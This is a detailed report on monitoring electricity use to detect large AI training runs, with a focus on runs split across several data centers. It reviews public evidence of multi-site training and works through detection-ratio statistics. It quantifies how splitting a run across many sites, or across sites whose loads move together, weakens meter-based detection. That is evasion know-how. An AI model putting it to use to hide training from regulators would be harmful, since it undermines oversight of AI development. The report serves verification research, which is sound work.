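# Training one AI model across several data centers and what that does to electricity-based detection

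## How electricity use could reveal a training run

Training one of the largest AI models takes as much electricity as a small city uses, and researchers have proposed monitoring electricity use to find out who is doing it. If governments made an international agreement to limit or license the training of very powerful models, each would want a way to check on the others without relying on their word. A facility that draws a hundred megawatts or more leaves traces on the grid. Those traces are easiest to interpret when a developer trains a model at one site, meaning one data-center campus with its own grid connection and meter. However, large cloud providers own many sites, in regions often hundreds of kilometers apart, connected by private fiber. A provider can divide one training run among several sites, so that no single meter records the whole load.

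### What a training run is

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text or other data, calculate which direction to move each parameter to improve the model's results on that batch (together, these directions form the gradient), and update the parameters. Each step starts from the model updated in the previous one, so the steps must run in order. A developer who wants to finish sooner with the same type of chip therefore has to use more chips in each step.

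Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many chips because it requires so much arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent run at around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic additions and multiplications of computing. Specialized chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) do this work. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a GPU in one of NVIDIA's current GB200 NVL72 racks has a theoretical speed of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A training run turns perhaps 30 percent of that into useful model arithmetic, a share known as model FLOP utilization (MFU). At that rate, one GPU would need about two thousand years to perform 10^26 operations.

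Developers do not want to wait even one year for a training run to finish. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, wrote the white paper *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with Epoch AI, a group that tracks the computing behind AI. The paper found that many runs now exceed 100 days and expected competition to keep them from growing much longer. Developers therefore run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips side by side for months.

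### From chips to megawatts

A chip's own power is less than half of what its work costs in electricity. The server around it holds other processors, memory and networking parts, further switches link the servers, and the building needs cooling and loses some power in conversion. Each layer adds a factor:

facility load = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment (IT power). Epoch AI estimates the three overhead factors at 1.53, 1.14 and 1.4 for a site with GB200 servers at peak operation. Their product is 2.44, so the GPUs account for about 40 percent of the load.

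From here on, this report uses an invented training run of realistic size as its example. The run has a facility load of 300 MW, trains a model with one trillion parameters, takes 5 seconds per step and lasts 100 days. Epoch AI starts with a rated power of 132 kW for each NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, then adds 10 percent for other computing equipment and multiplies by a PUE of 1.35, which gives 196 kW per rack. At that rate, 300 MW supplies about 1,530 racks, or 110,000 GPUs. The run would take 1.7 million steps and consume 720 gigawatt-hours. At 30 percent MFU, it would perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times the figure that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4.

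The overhead factors in this calculation are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database uses an IT overhead of 1.14 and a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. With those values, the same 1,530 racks would draw 276 MW at a big cloud company's site and 322 MW at most others. All of these figures are also based on rated power, which is a maximum. Epoch AI cautions that real consumption varies with the workload, so a meter at the example's site might well show less than 300 MW.

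### The largest runs and the largest sites

Few public estimates exist for the power used by single training runs, because many developers disclose too little about their hardware. In August 2025, EPRI estimated that the largest runs used 100 to 150 MW. The 150 MW figure is for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI trained on at least 100,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs at its Colossus site in Memphis. That cluster used 5 percent of the local utility's peak power. OpenAI had used about 22 MW to train GPT-4. From 2018 to 2025, the peak power of frontier runs grew by a factor of 2.2 per year.

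It is hard to confirm from individual models whether that growth has continued. *Frontier training power draw*, a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's model database, still put the record at "over one hundred megawatts" in August 2026. Given how fast the sites have grown, it seems more likely that newer figures were not disclosed than that growth stopped. One more year at the old rate would turn 150 MW into 330 MW, so the 300 MW in the running example is roughly what the trend implies for a large run in 2026. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW) in 2030, but it did not model whether anyone could supply that much power.

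Sites are better documented, because anyone with a satellite image can see them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November 2026:

| Site | Current IT power |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

At full operation, a facility's total load would be its IT power multiplied by its PUE (the ratio of total facility power to IT power). New Carlisle would draw about 1,240 MW if Amazon's usual PUE holds there. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Microsoft plans a Wisconsin site with 2,263 MW of IT power for 2028.

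These figures are capacities, and a site does not always use its full capacity or use it all for one training run. The run in the running example needs about 220 MW of IT power, a fifth of what New Carlisle can supply. It could start at one of the largest sites and leave most of the campus free for other work. This makes it less conspicuous than it would have been in 2024, when it would have needed more power than any single site could supply.

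### Who can measure a site's load

The utility that supplies a site has the most direct record of its electricity use, because it meters the grid connection for billing. Billing meters for large customers typically record average load over intervals of 15 minutes to an hour. A 15-minute average covers 180 steps of the example run, so it can show that a large load began and how long it lasted, but not how power rose and fell with each step. Grid operators typically receive readings from major substations every few seconds, because they have to balance supply and demand continuously.

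Both kinds of reading give one total for all the buildings and computations behind the grid connection. They also leave out electricity that the site generates itself. This omission matters when companies install gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, as xAI did in Memphis and as the first phase of Stargate Abilene did in Texas. To measure the full load of such a site, a monitor would also need fuel records or a second meter.

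A government can demand the utility's data for a site within its own borders if its laws allow. European authorities currently collect coarser data. *From Chips to Grids*, from the European technology-policy think tank interface, points out that monitoring frameworks there cover PUE and total electricity use but not how intensively the AI chips work. For a site abroad, a government would have to rely on an agreement or intelligence work.

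Outside observers cannot meter a site's electricity use, so they estimate its capacity, and they have become fairly good at it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units around a building on satellite images, reads the permits for backup generators, and sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a building is operating. For Stargate Abilene, it had six separate sources, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For New Carlisle, that is a range of 740 to 1,450 MW, three times as wide as the running example's entire power draw. Counting cooling units doesn't work for some buildings, such as those of Amazon's standard design, which show no obvious cooling equipment from above. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing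 capacity in December 2026. Satellite work of this kind can establish that a site large enough for a run exists, but it can hardly establish when a run began, because the chillers look much the same before and after.

### Why researchers proposed energy monitoring

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways of checking whether a country is keeping to an agreement on advanced AI. It considers two violations, an unauthorized data center and an unauthorized training run, such as one above an agreed number of FLOP. The paper classes energy monitoring as one of the "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that one state can use without the other's consent. A state could obtain grid data by espionage (passive monitoring) or use devices that measure activity on the grid (active monitoring).

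Monitoring electricity is attractive partly because it complements satellite imagery. A state may build a data center underground or disguise it, but it still has to supply the power. There is a precedent in economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. At known data centers, a similar check would compare a site's electricity use with the work its operator has declared.

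Wasil and colleagues expect that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data center would yield a reasonable approximation of the FLOP it performed. In the running example, an inspector measures 720 gigawatt-hours over 100 days and knows that the site holds NVL72 racks. At their full theoretical speed, the racks could have performed 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Real training runs in Epoch AI's database have achieved an MFU of between 17 and 55 percent, so if the site spent the whole period on training, it plausibly performed between 0.8 and 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. This estimate is precise enough to show that a run far above 10^26 FLOP was possible, but too imprecise to enforce a threshold in the middle of the range. An inspector who does not know which chips the site uses would have a less certain estimate, because the energy efficiency of leading GPUs has improved by about 40 percent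 a year. Three-year-old hardware would perform not much more than a third of the computation with the same electricity.

A larger difficulty is that converting electricity use into a number of operations doesn't show what the operations were for. The chips that train models can also run experiments and answer users' questions (inference), and in 2025 Epoch AI judged that training, experiments and inference each accounted for roughly a third of AI power demand. High consumption is expected at a site whose declared business is inference, so an analyst would look for a rise in load when the training run starts and a fall when it ends. Whether these changes stand out depends on how much the site's load normally varies.

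Wasil and colleagues call the method plausible in theory but "unproven in practice". They note that little work connects existing energy monitoring to data centers and training, and they expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations. They also briefly acknowledge that training is harder to detect by national technical means when a developer distributes the computation across several smaller sites.

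### One run on several meters

That clause contains the question. If a run of power P occupies N sites, each meter sees about P/N. The "about" covers uneven splits and differences in cooling between sites. For the running example:

| Sites | Load per site | Racks per site | GPUs per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 MW | 1,530 | 110,000 |
| 2 | 150 MW | 765 | 55,000 |
| 3 | 100 MW | 510 | 37,000 |
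| 6 | 50 MW | 255 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 30 MW | 153 | 11,000 |

Splitting a 300 MW training run across several data centers does not change its total power use, so anyone who could add up the readings from the right meters would still find it. But someone watching one site has a smaller signal to detect and no particular reason to combine its readings with those from another site four states away. A split does not by itself suggest bad intent, because local grids often cannot deliver gigawatts to one place, and companies have reported using several sites to get enough capacity.

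A training run can be divided because groups of chips can share the work within each step. Under data parallelism, each group holds a copy of the model, processes a different part of the batch and shares its updates with the others. Under pipeline parallelism, each group holds different layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next. Data parallelism is simpler to use between distant sites, but the copies begin to differ as soon as they have learned from different data. The exchange that makes them match again, called synchronization, requires a link between the sites, which a run on a single campus does not need.

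Detection also depends on who arranges the split. If the provider runs the training itself or knowingly permits it, the provider chooses the sites, decides what other work runs there at the same time, and holds the records of both, so a monitor cannot simply trust the provider's account. If a customer rents chips in several regions and the provider doesn't know what they are for, the customer has no control over the rest of each site's load. The provider can see how many chips the customer holds, how busy they are, and how much data moves between them, and it may be willing to tell a regulator.

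The two cases look identical at the electricity meter, and public information does not always distinguish them. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of Colossus 1 and its competitor Anthropic as the user. But Epoch AI reports that for many other sites, the deal between the chips' owner and the company using them is secret.

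## Which models have been trained across several data centers

Google, OpenAI and Meta have each reported training a large model on chips that were not all in one place. It is harder to find out how far apart the chips were, because developers usually write that they used "multiple data centers", and a data center can be a single building. For someone monitoring electricity use, the distance between the data centers matters more than their number. Buildings on one campus often share a grid connection, so one meter may still record all the electricity used by a run divided among them. Separate campuses have separate meters, and if the campuses are in different regions (cloud providers' term for their named groups of data centers), those meters may belong to different utilities in different states.

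### Buildings a few kilometers apart

Meta has published the most about training over distance. According to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 16,000 GPUs in one building. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, it used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, each with room for tens of thousands. Meta has kept running jobs of that size across buildings since then, but the paper does not name the later models.

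Li and colleagues at Meta don't name the site or say how far apart the buildings were, but they report that 99 percent of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds. Light travels about 18 km through optical fiber in that time. Messages inside one building could take 40 microseconds, nearly all of it spent in switches rather than in the cable, so the buildings were probably less than 10 km apart and may well have stood on one campus.

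Llama 4's training run probably drew roughly 150 MW if it used H100 GPUs, since Grok 3 and Grok 4 drew an estimated 150 MW with a similar number of them. All of that power went to one small area, where a single utility could probably have seen the whole run.

### Google's Gemini models

Google was the first developer to confirm that it had trained a frontier model at more than one site. In December 2023 it announced Gemini Ultra, the largest model in its first Gemini family. According to the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google trained the model in multiple data centers on "a large fleet" of its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The chips worked in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods. The chips within a SuperPod divided the model among themselves, while different SuperPods trained copies of the model on different data, a method called data parallelism. The training was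 synchronous, so all the copies had to synchronize at every step, and Google wrote that its network was fast enough for this. Google did not disclose how many SuperPods it used, but it must have used at least two, or 8,192 chips.

The technical report doesn't specify whether these data centers were on one campus. A week after the announcement, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had trained the model "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but he declined to say how many. Because he distinguished sites from the clusters inside them, his statement is the best evidence from any developer that a frontier training run has drawn power through more than one electricity meter. He gave no distances, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* still described both the number of sites and the distance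 between them as unclear.

Later Gemini models were also trained across several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, lists Gemini 1.5 as an example and adds that the exact distances between the data centers are not public. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, gives more detail about the next generation, which was trained on several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips "distributed across multiple datacenters", again with synchronous data parallelism. That means at least two pods, or 17,920 chips, though the number could be many times higher.

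Hardware failed several times an hour during the Gemini 2.5 run. When part of a pod dropped out, training continued without it at about 97 percent of normal speed until the part recovered. The power one site draws for a run can therefore fall and recover while the run continues elsewhere.

A more recent Google paper, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), suggests longer distances. It states that data parallelism makes it possible to train giant models on several supercomputers "in multiple regions" with more than 90 percent goodput, which is the rate of effective training progress after time lost to failures. The paper cites the Gemini 2.5 report, which mentions only data centers, and it also uses "data centers" itself in an earlier passage. As Google employees, Jouppi and colleagues may know something the report left out,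 or they may have used "regions" loosely. If they meant cloud regions, Gemini 2.5 would be the only frontier model here whose developer has reported training it in more than one, but a single phrase is weak evidence for that.

The best-known outside attempt to work out which sites Google uses is *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. It identifies two clusters of Google campuses. The first has campuses in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and in Omaha and Papillion, Nebraska, all about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, and another about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln, Nebraska. The second has three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. Patel and colleagues expected the Ohio cluster to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025 and the Iowa and Nebraska cluster to follow by 2026.

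They also reported that Google had software called MegaScaler, which divides a synchronous run among the pods on a campus and among the campuses in a region. If so, "multiple datacenters" would most naturally mean campuses a few tens of kilometers apart. In the Iowa and Nebraska group, even a run split over that short distance would cross a state line, so a regulator in one state might not see all the meters.

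The locations and the software are the analysts' findings, and Google has not confirmed that any Gemini model trained on those campuses. In the same report, Patel and colleagues forecast that Google would be able to conduct gigawatt-scale training across campuses in 2025. That forecast was about capacity, and EPRI's estimates for the largest actual runs that year were far lower.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In a video about the training, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company turned to "multicluster training" because the extra computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster", according to the transcript in *GPT 4.5*, a page of online notes about the model. He described the goal as another tenfold jump but did not give the number of chips.

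A cluster is a group of chips on one fast network, and one campus can hold several. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, adds only that the model trained on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", in the plural. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* counts GPT-4.5 as trained in several data centers. That may be right, since a company with spare room on one campus would probably have enlarged the cluster there. But Tootoonchian did not say in the transcribed passages that the clusters were in different data centers, and they could have been next to each other or in different states.

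### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has built the clearest example of distant sites meant to train one model together. Its first two Fairwater data centers are in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, roughly 1,000 km apart, and more are under construction elsewhere in the United States. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. The following month, Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* described the two sites as parts of an "AI superfactory". Each site can hold hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs on a single network.

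A dedicated long-distance network, the AI WAN (wide-area network), connects the sites. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for it, some of it new and some bought years earlier. The route is probably shorter than that, because network operators often count every strand in a cable separately. Patel and colleagues note that companies lay hundreds or even thousands of fiber pairs when they dig a trench, and a 600-mile cable with 200 strands would contain 120,000 miles of fiber. Patel told Transformer that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to link its data centers, and he took this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI knew how to train across them.

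Microsoft has the buildings, the chips and the link, but it has not named a model that trained in Wisconsin and Atlanta at the same time. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, described the superfactory as "a network of sites supporting that one job". In the same article, Mark Russinovich, the company's Azure technology chief, said that developers need to be able to train across regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because they had not reached Microsoft's scale. He may not have known what Google was doing, but his remark suggests that training across regions was still a new problem for Microsoft in late 2025.

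"One job" may also cover more than a single training run. In Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, a more technical account of the same project, Scott Guthrie, the head of its cloud business, explains that training now includes pre-training on large amounts of data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. The AI WAN lets Microsoft assign these to different sites. Wisconsin could pre-train a model while Atlanta produced training data for its next stage. Both sites would then have helped make the model without sharing a synchronous run, so there would be no particular reason for their electricity loads to rise and fall together.

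### Google's Virgo network

SiliconANGLE's *Google announces innovations in mega-scale networking for the agentic era* (2026) reports that Google announced a comparable system for its own chips on April 22, 2026. The Virgo network can connect up to 134,000 of Google's eighth-generation TPUs in one data center. Google Cloud advertises that it can join more than a million TPUs "across multiple data center sites" into one training cluster. With at most 134,000 chips in each data center, such a cluster would need at least eight of them.

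It is not clear how far apart those data centers can be. In Google's announcement of Virgo, Arjun Singh, an engineering fellow at the company, describes the design philosophy as "campus-as-a-computer", which suggests short distances. Google Cloud says in a separate description that Virgo carries the traffic between chips, while Jupiter, an older network, provides access to the long-distance links. A cluster could therefore extend beyond a campus, but the connection between campuses would differ from the connection within one. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* makes the general point that two large clusters joined by a fast link do not necessarily behave like one system, because distance adds delays that no cable can remove.

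Google claims that the system can support a million chips. As with Fairwater, the company doesn't name a model trained on the system. But Virgo is part of a service for cloud customers, so companies may no longer need to own the sites to train a model across several of them.

### Newer models and longer distances

Public information about specific models lags behind these networks. In June 2026, Jouppi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5, then a year old, as their example of training in several data centers. Li and colleagues had used Llama 4 in May. Developers could easily have trained newer models the same way without disclosing it, so the age of these examples is weak evidence about current practice.

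Meta had not yet trained a model across regions. Li and colleagues describe this as the next step, for models that will need millions of GPUs in regions that may be more than 200 km apart. To prepare, they built a test system inside a data center, using spools of fiber up to 500 km long to reproduce the delay of a long link. Other companies have run tests over real distances, including NVIDIA over 1,000 km and Google across four regions. These tests show what the methods can do, and later sections discuss the loss in speed and model quality.

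Patel and colleagues had expected long distances to change the training method. They wrote in 2024 that all frontier models used synchronous training, but that developers were shifting toward methods in which sites wait for each other less often. The published frontier runs do not yet show that shift. Gemini 2.5 was trained synchronously. Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so that model developers would not have to work out whether the network had caused a bad result.

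### Why developers divide a run

Developers most often cite electric power as the reason for training across several data centers. Russinovich and his colleagues at Microsoft said the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are far apart because of where land and power were available. Guthrie wrote that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and Singh gave the same reason for Virgo. Li and colleagues wrote that limits on power, the grid and cooling will determine how far apart Meta's future buildings are.

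Kurian mentioned power too, but the first reason he gave was resilience, because if one site has a power failure, the others can continue. OpenAI's reason was that no single cluster had enough computing capacity. Tootoonchian did not say whether the shortage was of chips, buildings or electricity.

The reason for splitting a run affects how much electricity it uses at each site. A developer who splits a run because each site has reached its power limit will fill the sites, so each site's share of the run will be large. If the developer is instead using whatever chips are free, or wants protection against failures, there is no such reason to fill a site, and the run could occupy a modest part of several campuses that are busy with other work. A run spread this way would be harder to detect. OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5 fits this pattern at least as well as it fits full sites.

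### The size of each share

The sites that companies have built for training across data centers are very large. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Fairwater Atlanta alone could perform about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Common estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 70 runs add up to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as the 300 MW run in this report's example. Atlanta alone was therefore large enough in December 2025 for Microsoft to train the example model there. Lee expected Fairwater Wisconsin to have almost ten times Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2027. A run that needed both sites would be far larger than the example, and so would the part of it done at each site.

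The same holds for a hypothetical run that Epoch AI designed to see whether spreading the load could solve the power problem. It would draw a total of 10 GW across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Split equally, that is about 830 MW per site, close to the current IT power of the whole Stargate Abilene campus. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they turn to training across distant sites.

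Training across Google's campuses in Iowa and Nebraska would be harder to detect from electricity use. If Google split the 300 MW training run in the example equally among the four campuses, each would use 75 MW. Patel and colleagues put the western part of Council Bluffs alone at close to 300 MW of IT capacity in 2024, and much of it served ordinary Google products. A campus that large is easy to see, but a 75 MW rise in its power use could have several explanations.

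Microsoft's AI WAN also connects earlier generations of its AI supercomputers, so a training run could in principle include many smaller shares at older data centers. None of the developers discussed here has reported training a frontier model that way. Among the confirmed cases, only Llama 4 comes with measurements showing that the data centers were close together. Analysts interpret the evidence on Gemini as pointing to short distances, and there is no evidence about distance for GPT-4.5.

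| Model or system | Sites | Distance | Scale | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Several buildings, possibly one campus | Less than about 18 km | More than 100,000 GPUs | Strong: Meta published the scale and the delays |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | Several, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | At least 8,192 TPUs | Strong for several sites, none for distance |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | Several data centers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Moderate: a governance paper citing Google |
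| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several data centers | Undisclosed | At least 17,920 TPUs | Strong for several data centers, weak for several regions |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Several clusters | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Strong for several clusters, weak for several sites |
| Google's Iowa and Nebraska campuses | Four | 24 to 80 km | About 1 GW forecast for 2026 | Analysts' estimate, with no confirmed model |
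| Microsoft Fairwater (2025) | Two, with more planned | About 1,000 km | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs per site when full | Strong for the sites and the link, with no named model |
| Google Virgo (2026) | Several data centers | Undisclosed | More than 1 million TPUs possible | Google's claim about capacity, with no named model |

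## How large each site's share is beside its ordinary load variation

In the example, each of Google's four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska would carry a 75 MW share. A rise of that size would be obvious at a campus whose load normally stays within 5 MW of its average, but it would not stand out at one whose load moves by 100 MW in an ordinary week.

### The detection ratio at one site

The usual measure of variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a reading and the average of all readings. Suppose a site's facility load averages μ before the run, with a standard deviation of σ, both in megawatts. The σ covers the site's ordinary variation, which comes from weather, users, repairs and other computing work. When a run with total power P starts on N equal sites, the average load at each rises from μ to μ + P/N. The detection ratio is the size of that rise in standard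 deviations:

detection ratio at one site = (P/N) / σ

The average load μ drops out of the calculation, so a larger site hides a run better only if its load also varies more.

Assume for now that σ is 10 MW at every site. The 300 MW run has a ratio of 30 on one site. On six sites, each share is 50 MW and the ratio is 5. On thirty sites, each share is 10 MW and the ratio is 1.

The ratio needed for detection depends on how many false alarms a monitor can tolerate. If ordinary variation followed a normal distribution, 0.13 percent of readings would be more than three standard deviations above the average. A meter that records every 15 minutes produces 35,040 readings a year, so an alarm set at that level would give about 47 false alarms a year at each site. A share with a ratio of 5 would set it off in 98 percent of readings, a ratio of 2.5 in 31 percent, and a ratio of 1 in 2 percent. Real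 loads follow daily cycles and jump suddenly, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They suggest that a run becomes hard to notice from individual readings once the ratio falls below about 3.

### What the meters have recorded

No utility or operator appears to have published the standard deviation of load for any identified AI campus or hyperscale site (a very large data center run by a big cloud company), so the 10 MW in the example is illustrative. Several sets of similar measurements show what causes the variation and roughly how large it might be.

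The most relevant measurements come from Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis* (Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues, 2026) used readings from 46 transformers at 12 substations belonging to the researchers' employer, the utility Dominion Energy. The utility records the load about every four seconds, and the researchers averaged the readings by the hour. An algorithm then grouped the transformers by the shape and size of their daily load changes. One group had nearly flat, irregular loads, which the researchers attributed to large hyperscale data centers that typically draw more than 100 MW. Its average daily range was about a fifth of that in the group that mostly served homes and ordinary businesses.

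These results probably understate the variation that a monitor would face. Ghosh and colleagues left out facilities that were still filling up, and for the summer analysis they chose two days with no transformer switching. The data cover hour-to-hour variation at settled sites but not month-to-month changes. Dominion also could not confirm what kind of data center each transformer served. The scale of the megawatt values differs between the paper's table and its plots, so neither can be used to set a figure for σ.

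The same data suggest that cooling is one cause of this variation. In summer, the hourly load of the hyperscale group had a correlation of 0.90 with the outside temperature, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. In winter the correlation was close to zero. Cooling equipment runs harder on hot days and is needed much less in cold weather.

Da Silva, Torquato and Freitas (2026), in *Probabilistic Power Demand Model For Colocation Data Centers*, also identified temperature as a major cause of daily variation. They studied six Brazilian data centers that rent space to many companies, with readings every 15 minutes from October 2023 to August 2025. Their formula for chiller efficiency implies that removing 100 MW of heat takes about 23 MW of electricity at 20°C outside and 28 MW at 30°C, so a site producing that much heat would draw about 5 MW more on a warm afternoon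 than during the night before. Large AI sites with more efficient cooling should vary less, because at a PUE of 1.2, cooling and all other overheads take only 20 MW for every 100 MW of computing.

Britain has the most open data on data center loads. UK Power Networks' *Data Centre Demand Profiles* gives half-hourly loads for about 100 data centers, and the current version goes back to January 2023. To protect customers, UK Power Networks removes site names and publishes each load as a percentage of the site's connection capacity. It classes every site only as company-owned or shared by several tenants, so readers can't tell which sites are AI campuses.

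Researchers who plan power grids have filled the gap with assumptions that differ widely. They often describe a load by its load factor, which is its average divided by its peak. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) assumes a load factor of 90 percent and then keeps data-center load constant all year, which amounts to setting σ at zero. Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos (2026), in *Powering the Future of AI*, derived one British and one American profile from historical data and labeled them with load factors of 60 and 45 percent. A low load factor can come from daily swings or from growth during the year, so these figures do not show how much a stable site's load varies.

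A third profile gives a rough range for σ. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a tool from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to generate a year of load for a busy facility with mixed work. The load averages 83.3 MW and peaks at 87.9 MW. If it rose and fell in a smooth daily wave, σ would be 3.3 MW, or 3.9 percent of the average. If it varied at random around the average, the highest of 8,760 hourly values would typically lie 3.8 standard deviations above it, so σ would be 1.2 MW, or 1.5 percent. At these percentages, a site with a σ of 10 MW would have an average load of about 250 to 680 MW. That is realistic for a large campus, but because the profile is synthetic, the result shows only that 10 MW is plausible.

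Grid engineers' reports about AI seem to conflict with all of this, but much of the conflict comes from a difference in time scale. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, describes the load of traditional data centers as stable, AI inference as moderately variable and AI training as highly variable. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed power recordings from single servers. During training, most of the variation came from swings lasting 1 to 10 seconds, and the training steps repeated every 10 to 13 seconds. These swings almost disappear in a 15-minute reading.

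Changes that took 10 seconds or longer accounted for more of the power variation during inference for live users than during training. Xie and colleagues also expect inference load to follow users' daily rhythm, which a billing meter would record. A site that mostly trains models may therefore look steadier on such a meter than one that mostly runs inference, even though its power varies more from second to second. The recordings cannot confirm this for a whole campus, because the combined load of tens of thousands of servers may not vary in the same way as the load of one.

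### Adding the meters together

If a monitor adds up the readings from all N sites, the run raises the total by its full power P. The ordinary variation grows more slowly, because one site is often above its average while another is below. For loads that vary independently, the variances add up, the variance being the square of the standard deviation. N equal sites have a total variance of Nσ², so the standard deviation of their sum is σ√N. This gives the pooled detection ratio:

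pooled detection ratio = P / (σ√N)

It is √N times as high as the ratio at one site. For the 300 MW run with σ at 10 MW:

| Sites | Share per site | Ratio at one site | Pooled ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 MW | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 MW | 10 | 17.3 |
| 6 | 50 MW | 5 | 12.2 |
| 12 | 25 MW | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 10 MW | 1 | 5.5 |

If a run is split across twelve sites, a monitor watching only one would miss it in about two out of three readings, but the combined load of all twelve would be far above normal. To reduce the ratio of the run's measured load to ordinary load variation to 3, the provider would need ten sites if the monitor has a meter at only one, and a hundred if it has a meter at every site. Combining the readings makes the run easier to detect, but someone would need the right to do so.

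The monitor must also know which sites' meter readings to add together. Suppose a provider has thirty sites and uses six of them for the run. If the monitor adds all thirty, the other 24 contribute variation but no signal, and the ratio falls from 12.2 to 5.5. If the monitor has readings from only three of the six, the ratio is 8.7, even though half of the run is missing.

A monitor who suspects that six of the thirty sites are involved, but doesn't know which six, could test all 593,775 possible groups. Some groups will look unusual by chance, so the monitor would have to raise the threshold from 3 to about 5.2 standard deviations to keep the probability of any false alarm at 5 percent. The true group's ratio of 12.2 would still be well above that threshold.

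Simply adding the sites' loads works less well when some sites are much steadier than others. Suppose the run draws 50 MW at each of the six sites, and σ is 25 MW at five of them and 2 MW at the sixth. The sum has a ratio of only 5.4, because most of its variation comes from the five more variable sites. Giving the steady site more weight works better. With the best weights, the combined ratio is the square root of the sum of the squared single-site ratios, which is 25.4 here. Nearly all of that comes from the steady site, whose own ratio is 25.

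### When the sites vary together

The √N advantage depends on load varying independently at each site, but some causes of variation affect many sites at once. A heat wave can cover several states. Users across a continent are awake at roughly the same hours, and a popular new product can raise the load at every site that serves it.

The correlation between two sites, ρ, measures how closely their loads move together, from 0 for independent loads to 1 for loads in perfect step. Each pair of sites then adds 2ρσ² to the variance of the sum. N sites form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the total variance is Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ², and the ratio becomes:

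pooled detection ratio = P / (σ√(N(1 + (N−1)ρ)))

With ρ at 0.3, the pooled ratio falls from 8.7 to 4.2 for twelve sites and from 5.5 to 1.8 for thirty. Adding more meters then brings little improvement, because the pooled ratio can be at most 1/√ρ times the single-site ratio, or about 1.8 times here, however many sites are monitored. If ρ were 1, pooling would bring no advantage.

Nobody has published ρ, the correlation between site loads, for the sites of one provider, but the Virginia data suggest that it could be high for sites with the same weather. If two loads each have a correlation of 0.90 with the same temperature and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. Twelve such sites would have a pooled ratio of 2.8, only slightly better than the 2.5 at one site. Sites in different regions have different weather, which lowers the correlation, although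 their afternoons are still within a few hours of each other.

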